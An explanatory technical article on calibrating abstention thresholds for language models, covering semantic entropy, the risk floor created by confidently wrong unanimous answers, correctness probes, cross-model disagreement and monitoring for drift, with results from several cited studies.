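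Training can also reward abstaining. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with an adjustable reward for "I don't know". A moderate reward significantly reduced wrong answers without much loss of performance, particularly in larger models. But this method fixes the trade-off during training, whereas an operator can change a threshold outside the model at any time.

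### When the questions or the model change

A threshold is reliable only under the conditions in which it was calibrated. Suppose a system's answers are wrong 3% of the time on easy topics and 15% of the time on hard ones. If hard topics make up 10% of its answers, the overall risk is 4.2%. If their share grows to 40%, the risk rises to 7.8%, even though neither the model nor the threshold has changed.

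A new version of the model may give higher probabilities to all its answers, right or wrong, so more of them pass the old threshold. Changing the prompt, the sampling temperature, the entailment model or the encoder can also shift the scores. Any of these changes calls for a new calibration, and customers of commercial models should pin the version they use if the provider allows it.

Coverage is the easiest warning sign to track because it needs no labels. If a system normally answers 70% of questions, its coverage over 1,000 questions should stay within about three percentage points of that. A larger change suggests the questions or the scores have changed. But steady coverage doesn't prove the threshold still works, because a new model version could make different mistakes with the same confidence.

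Detecting those mistakes requires labels, which the operator can get by having people check a random sample of the answers that users saw. With a target of 5% and 200 checked answers, 4 or fewer errors are good evidence that the risk is within the target, and 16 or more are good evidence that it isn't. Counts in between are inconclusive, so a small monthly sample will catch only large changes. Checking some of the withheld answers as well shows whether the system has become too cautious.

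Rerunning a fixed set of labelled questions helps separate the two causes. If the results get worse, something in the system has changed. If they stay the same while the error rate on live questions rises, the questions have probably changed. Small differences may be noise, because sampled scores vary from run to run. Pishehvar and colleagues' two arithmetic runs had different AUROCs even though they used the same 96 questions and models.

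The parts of the system that produce the score are also worth monitoring. Pishehvar and colleagues tried a cheaper router that looked up similar past questions by their embeddings. In two runs, the stored and new questions were embedded with different encoders. The software raised no error, but in one of the runs the router did worse than chance. They noticed only because the similarity between each new question and its nearest stored neighbours had fallen to between 0.01 and 0.03, and they added an automatic warning for such low values.

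## Where agreement between samples misleads

*Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* (2025) describes a language model that was asked to divide a third by a half. The model read "a third" as 3, computed 3 / 0.5, and answered 6 so consistently that the semantic entropy was zero. The right answer is two thirds. No score based on the spread of samples can flag a confidently wrong answer like this, which the model repeats with little variation. When a question has several right answers, these scores make the opposite mistake and treat correct answers as uncertain.

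### The risk floor

Suppose a system draws ten samples for each of 1,000 questions. On 600 questions all ten agree, so the entropy is zero, but 72 of those 600 answers are wrong. The strictest threshold that allows any answers allows all 600, with a selective risk of 12%. As with tied confidence values, no threshold can separate the wrong answers from the right ones, and answering a random half of the group would leave the expected risk at 12%. A looser threshold adds questions on which the samples disagreed, and those answers are usually wrong more often. The system therefore cannot reduce its risk below 12%, and an operator with a 5% target would have to decline every question.

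The AUROC can still be fairly high. If 240 of the other 400 answers are wrong, and entropy ranks those 400 no better than chance, the AUROC over all 1,000 questions is 0.77.

Drawing more samples helps detect an error only if the model's answers vary. If a wrong answer has a probability of 0.9, ten samples all give that answer 35% of the time, and twenty samples do so 12% of the time. At a probability of 0.99, the figures are 90% and 82%.

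Arana and colleagues' test had such a floor, since 9.5% of the unanimous answers were wrong. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* (2026) reports that Llama 3 8B gave ten identical outputs for about 12% of the SQuAD questions it answered wrongly. That 12% is a share of the errors, so it doesn't give the risk floor, which also depends on how many right answers were unanimous.

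### Adding a probe to entropy

Phillips and colleagues tested whether a correctness probe could separate answers that entropy leaves tied. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA, BioASQ and MedicalQA, a set of open-ended medical questions. Each model answered once at a temperature of 0.1 and ten more times at 1. The probe, a logistic regression, read the model's activations just before it began to answer, and a second regression combined its output with the semantic entropy. The AUROC values on TriviaQA were:

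| Model | Semantic entropy | Probe | Combined | Rank correlation of entropy and probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 | 0.813 | 0.863 | 0.51 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 | 0.888 | 0.910 | 0.54 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 | 0.752 | 0.785 | 0.34 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.823 | 0.750 | 0.796 | 0.50 |

Qwen's samples agreed unanimously on many questions, but only some of those answers were right. The probe gave these questions different scores, often assigning a higher risk to the wrong answers. This explains why the combination helped Qwen but slightly hurt Llama, whose entropy was already a good guide.

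For Ministral on BioASQ, semantic entropy couldn't bring the error rate below 15% without declining to answer nearly every question, while the combined score could. The combined score had a lower AUROC (0.791 against 0.811) but a better E-AURC (0.114 against 0.132). It ranked the answers slightly worse overall but better among the most certain ones, which matter most when the allowed error rate is low.

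The paper's tables support its claim of consistent gains mainly for the average token log-probability, where adding the probe raised the AUROC in 10 of 12 combinations of model and question set. Adding it to semantic entropy raised the AUROC in five and lowered it in seven. E-AURC improved in seven, and target calibration error, the average gap between target and actual risk, improved in five.

MedicalQA was the clearest exception. The models got only 17% to 23% of its questions right, and for Ministral the combination lowered the AUROC from 0.772 to 0.628. Phillips and colleagues suggest that low accuracy makes the probe harder to calibrate. The combination may also have relied too heavily on the probe, because they fitted both on the same questions, and a probe looks more accurate on the questions it was fitted on than on new ones. Fitting the two on separate questions would avoid this,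 but the method already needed 700 labelled questions for each model and question set.

### Whether other scores detect these errors

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, tested several kinds of score on confidently wrong answers alone. They counted an error as self-consistent if the greedy answer and 15 samples at a temperature of 0.5 all had the same meaning. They then measured how well each score separated these errors from right answers, and did the same for an equal number of errors that varied between samples. Averaged over four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters and two question sets, the AUROC values were:

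| Score | Self-consistent errors | Errors that varied |
|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.463 | 0.882 |
| Token probability | 0.563 | 0.754 |
| P(True) | 0.664 | 0.788 |
| Probe trained on the other question set | 0.749 | 0.886 |

The semantic entropy result almost follows from the definition, because these errors have the lowest possible entropy and right answers can at best tie with them. The other rows are more informative. Token probability was only a little better than chance, so a wrong answer that a model repeats usually has a high probability too. The probe lost some accuracy but remained useful.

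### What pushes samples towards agreement

A low sampling temperature can make samples agree even when the model gives substantial probability to another answer. Suppose a wrong one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 and the right one 0.2. At a temperature of 1, ten samples are all wrong 11% of the time. A temperature of 0.5 changes the probabilities to 0.94 and 0.06, so all ten are wrong 54% of the time. Tan and colleagues sampled at 0.5, so they probably counted more self-consistent errors than they would have at 1.

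Post-training, which includes instruction tuning, appears to have a similar effect in some models. *The Illusion of Certainty* (Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues, 2025) compared pre-trained and instruction-tuned versions of three models on TriviaQA, using a measure interpreted like AUROC. Semantic entropy's score fell from 0.91 to 0.76 for Gemma 3 12B and from 0.87 to 0.73 for Qwen2.5 14B, but rose from 0.80 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B. *Selectively Answering Ambiguous Questions* (Cole, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested Google's PaLM, scoring each answer by the share of samples that matched it. Instruction tuning lowered the AUROC of this score from 0.830 to 0.797 on clear questions from Natural Questions. Greater agreement between samples probably explains these drops, but neither study directly measured how often the samples were unanimous.

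A model can also learn a falsehood that many people believe. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions about common misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found that semantic entropy had an AUROC of only 0.58, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes. Average entropy was 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones, both close to zero. The test used only five samples, at a temperature of 0.7, which would itself have increased agreement.

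A model can also be confidently wrong without holding a false belief. *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (2025) found high certainty in a significant share of the false answers a model gave despite having the right knowledge. Similarly, the model that divided 3 by 0.5 had misread the question, not learned a wrong fact about fractions.

### Larger models and reasoning models

Tan and colleagues counted errors for nine Qwen and Llama models with 1 to 72 billion parameters. The larger models made far fewer errors that varied between samples, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more. Suppose a small model makes 300 errors that vary and 80 that repeat, and a larger one makes 100 and 80. The larger model makes fewer than half as many errors, but the share that sampling can't detect rises from 21% to 44%. Its risk floor may still fall, because it also gives more unanimous correct answers.

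For reasoning, the best evidence comes from switching it on and off in the same model. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* did this with Qwen3 8B and 32B on 1,171 problems in mathematics, science and general knowledge, sampling eight answers to each. It measured the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem coincide:

collision index = Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

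where n is the number of wrong answers and nₐ the number that give the particular wrong answer a. If five of the eight answers are wrong, and four of those five are 42, the index is 12/20, or 0.6.

Reasoning raised the index in all ten comparisons, by a median of 0.133. For the 8B model on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, it rose from 0.379 to 0.509. The median increase was still 0.124 on problems the model had trouble with both with and without reasoning, so the rise wasn't just due to reasoning leaving only the harder problems unsolved. But reasoning also reduced the share of problems on which fewer than half of the samples were right, from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. A model that reasons therefore makes fewer errors, but its errors agree more often, so the error rate among its unanimous answers could rise or fall.

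When questions are hard, a model's samples can agree and still often be wrong. The same paper cites a study by Ding in which GPT-4.1 was wrong on 48% of the GPQA Diamond questions for which more than 80% of its samples agreed. The figure is approximate because students had submitted the runs without recording the exact model version. Some agreement on multiple-choice questions also comes from a preference for certain answer positions. When Ding shuffled the options, the accuracy of the majority answer fell from 50% to 29%.

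### When right answers disagree

"What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" has three right answers: heat, fuel and oxygen. A model that knows all three and names each equally often has a semantic entropy of ln 3, or 1.10, so a system that abstains above 0.9 would probably withhold its answer even though all three are correct. Token probabilities have the same problem, since each answer has a probability of at most 1/3.

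Ambiguous questions, such as the one about the Eagles' latest Super Bowl, can also produce varied answers. Cole and colleagues studied this in 2023 with AmbigQA, whose annotators wrote out the possible readings of each question and an answer to each. PaLM first wrote one reading and then answered it. An answer counted as right if it fitted any of the readings. On clear questions, the probability of the answer and the share of matching samples had similar AUROCs, 0.843 and 0.830. On ambiguous ones, the AUROC fell to 0.731 for the probability but only to 0.821 for the share of matching samples. Part of this gap is an artefact, because the probability also covered the text of the reading, while the share compared only the final answers.

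Cole and colleagues also used their scores to predict which questions were ambiguous. The best method was right 58% of the time, compared with 53% for calling every question ambiguous.

Questions with several right answers seem to cause more trouble. *MAQA* (2024), which introduced a collection of them, found that they lowered AUROC much more than AmbigQA's ambiguous questions did. Tomov and colleagues went further and argued that no score computed from a model's answers alone can cope. They compare the model's distribution over answers, p, with an ideal distribution p\*, and split the total uncertainty into two parts:

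cross-entropy of p\* and p = entropy of p\* + divergence of p from p\*

The entropy of p\* is the uncertainty in the question itself, and the divergence measures the model's error. Suppose a model splits its answers equally among three options. The divergence is 0 if all three are equally good and 1.10 if only one is right. The model's answers are the same in both cases, so nothing computed from them alone can tell the cases apart. This problem disappears when the question is known to have only one right answer, because the entropy of p\* is then zero and widely spread answers must mean that the right one has a low probability.

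To test this, Tomov and colleagues estimated p\* by counting how often Wikipedia mentions each correct answer together with the question's subject. For the fire triangle, the counts were 31 for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen. They measured how well each score ranked questions by their divergence, where 0.5 is chance. Across six models, semantic entropy achieved 0.73 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, 0.52 to 0.59 on 468 questions from MAQA and 0.57 to 0.67 on 2,553 questions from AmbigQA.

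The experiment shows that entropy doesn't measure how closely a model matches the ideal distribution p\*, but not whether entropy can still pick out wrong answers, which is what selective answering needs. A model that always says "heat" diverges widely from p\*, but its answer is right every time, and few users need it to say "oxygen" 28% of the time.

Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026), in *Why Don't You Know?*, tested that directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions, using GPT-5 for the drafts and people to check them. One question in each set had a single right answer and another had several, such as "Name one of the two main factions in the English Civil War." The third lacked a detail that it needed, as in a question about the main language of "that region". The prediction rejection ratios for semantic entropy were:

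| Model | One right answer | Several right answers | One right answer, with ambiguous questions mixed in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.611 | 0.640 | 0.530 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.605 | 0.484 | 0.434 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 0.533 | 0.530 | 0.392 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.743 | 0.237 | 0.478 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.454 | 0.252 | 0.389 |
| Average | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 |

On questions with several right answers, entropy was less useful but still clearly better than chance. The decline was concentrated in the two most accurate models, perhaps because a model that rarely makes mistakes gives differing answers mostly where several are right. GPT-4.1 made only 28 errors on the questions with one right answer and 44 on those with several, so its results are noisy. Switching to stated confidence wouldn't have helped, since its average fell from 0.611 to 0.262 on questions with several right answers, the largest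 drop among the 16 scores tested.

Ambiguous questions had the opposite effect on the scores. The models usually settled on one reading and answered with less apparent uncertainty than they showed on ordinary wrong answers. They asked for the missing detail in at most 3.5% of cases, though the prompt's instruction to provide only the answer discouraged this. Goloburda and colleagues counted every direct answer to these questions as wrong, but Cole and colleagues accepted any answer that fitted a possible reading. An ambiguous question can therefore lead to a confidently wrong answer or to harmless disagreement between samples, depending on how the model interprets it and what the user meant.

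If an operator writes the questions, the simplest solution is to word them so that only one answer is right. When users write the questions, the system needs a signal other than the spread of answers to decide when to ask for clarification.

### Rewording, other models, probes and sources

Samples may agree only because of the question's exact wording, and rewording the question can make them disagree. "What is 1/3 divided by 1/2?" is harder to misread than "What is a third divided by a half?" *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a "semantic illusion" as a wrong answer that the model corrects for at least one wording with the same meaning. If the model answers every version wrongly and without expressing doubt, the paper calls this a confabulation. Farquhar and colleagues use that word for nearly the reverse, arbitrary errors. Rewording can expose only the semantic illusions.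 This needn't take more compute, because a system can draw two samples from each of five wordings instead of ten from one. But a rewording that accidentally changes the meaning creates disagreement where there was no error.

Another option is to compare the answers of different models. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, add a term for this to the average distance between a model's own answers:

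total uncertainty = average distance between the model's answers and those of the comparison models

disagreement between models = total uncertainty − average distance between the model's own answers

If a model names Sydney as Australia's capital in every sample, the average distance between its answers is zero. If three of four other models consistently name Canberra and the fourth names Sydney, the total uncertainty is 0.75, all of it from disagreement between models. According to MIT's *A better method for identifying overconfident large language models*, the easiest way to get a suitable group was to use models trained by different companies.

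The researchers compared two samples from each of five models with ten samples from one. The models had 7 to 9 billion parameters, and the tasks included question answering, translation, summarization and mathematics. Total uncertainty had a higher average AUROC on every task, by up to 0.15. On SimpleQA, AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.70 for GPT-4o and from 0.53 to 0.58 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Among the 5% of answers with the most self-agreement, disagreement with other models was significantly higher when the answer was wrong, so comparing models found errors that sampling one model had missed.

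The effect on the accuracy users would see was smaller. When the system answered 80% of the questions, accuracy rose from 69.0% to 70.2% on TriviaQA and from 66.2% to 69.2% on HotpotQA, whose questions require combining several facts. On TruthfulQA it fell from 75.0% to 73.0%, possibly because models trained on similar text share the same misconceptions. The area under the risk-coverage curve still improved there too.

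How well comparing models works depends on how often they make the same mistake. Tan and colleagues found that Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same errors on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5 14B made self-consistent errors, but models with more similar training may share more of them. Comparing models also doesn't help when a question has several right answers, since two models may prefer different ones. In Tomov and colleagues' experiment, disagreement among three models scored 0.85 to 0.87 on TriviaQA and about 0.50 on the questions from MAQA.

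A probe can use a second model too. Tan and colleagues had another model read each answer, trained a probe on that model's activations, and took a weighted average of its score and the original probe's, with weights chosen on validation questions. For self-consistent errors, this raised the average AUROC from 0.749 to 0.828 when the probes were trained on the other question set. A larger second model helped more on science questions answered by Qwen2.5 7B. The original probe, trained on similar questions, had an AUROC of 0.825, which rose to 0.845 with Llama 3.2 3B and to 0.879 with Llama 3.1 70B. The method requires labelled answers and access to both models' activations.

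Checking an answer against a document, database or calculator brings in evidence from outside the models, so it can catch an error they all share. Goloburda and colleagues recommend supplementing uncertainty scores with retrieval, verification and human oversight, but did not test them. A source can be out of date or fail to cover the question, and a model that compares the answer with the source can misread either one. A system that checks sources only for high-entropy answers will miss the confidently wrong ones, so some unanimous answers need checking too.

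### Plotting the zero-entropy group

An operator can find the risk floor before choosing a threshold by plotting the error rate on labelled questions against their entropy, starting with the zero-entropy group. The plot should also show each group's size. With 72 errors in 600 unanimous answers, the 95% interval for the error rate is about 9.5% to 15%, which rules out a 5% target. With 11 errors in 90, the interval is about 6% to 21%, which is too wide to show whether the floor is tolerable or serious.

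The next step is to read the errors in that group, because some may be correct answers with faulty labels. *Calibrating Verbal Uncertainty as a Linear Feature to Reduce Hallucinations* found several kinds of faulty label among low-entropy "hallucinations", including wrong reference answers and right answers that the judge model sometimes rejected. If 30 of the 72 errors are faulty labels, the floor drops from 12% to 7%. In other cases the ten samples were right, and only the separate low-temperature answer shown to the user was wrong. A system can catch these cases by checking that the answer it shows belongs to the same meaning cluster as the samples.

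Reading the correct answers with the highest entropy helps show whether the system is withholding good answers. This is happening if many of those answers belong to questions with several correct answers, and a stricter threshold would make it worse.

If the floor is still above the target after these corrections, no entropy threshold is likely to meet it. The operator then needs a second score, such as a probe or disagreement with another model. The operator should measure that score's AUROC within the zero-entropy group, because a high AUROC over all questions may come entirely from errors that entropy already catches.
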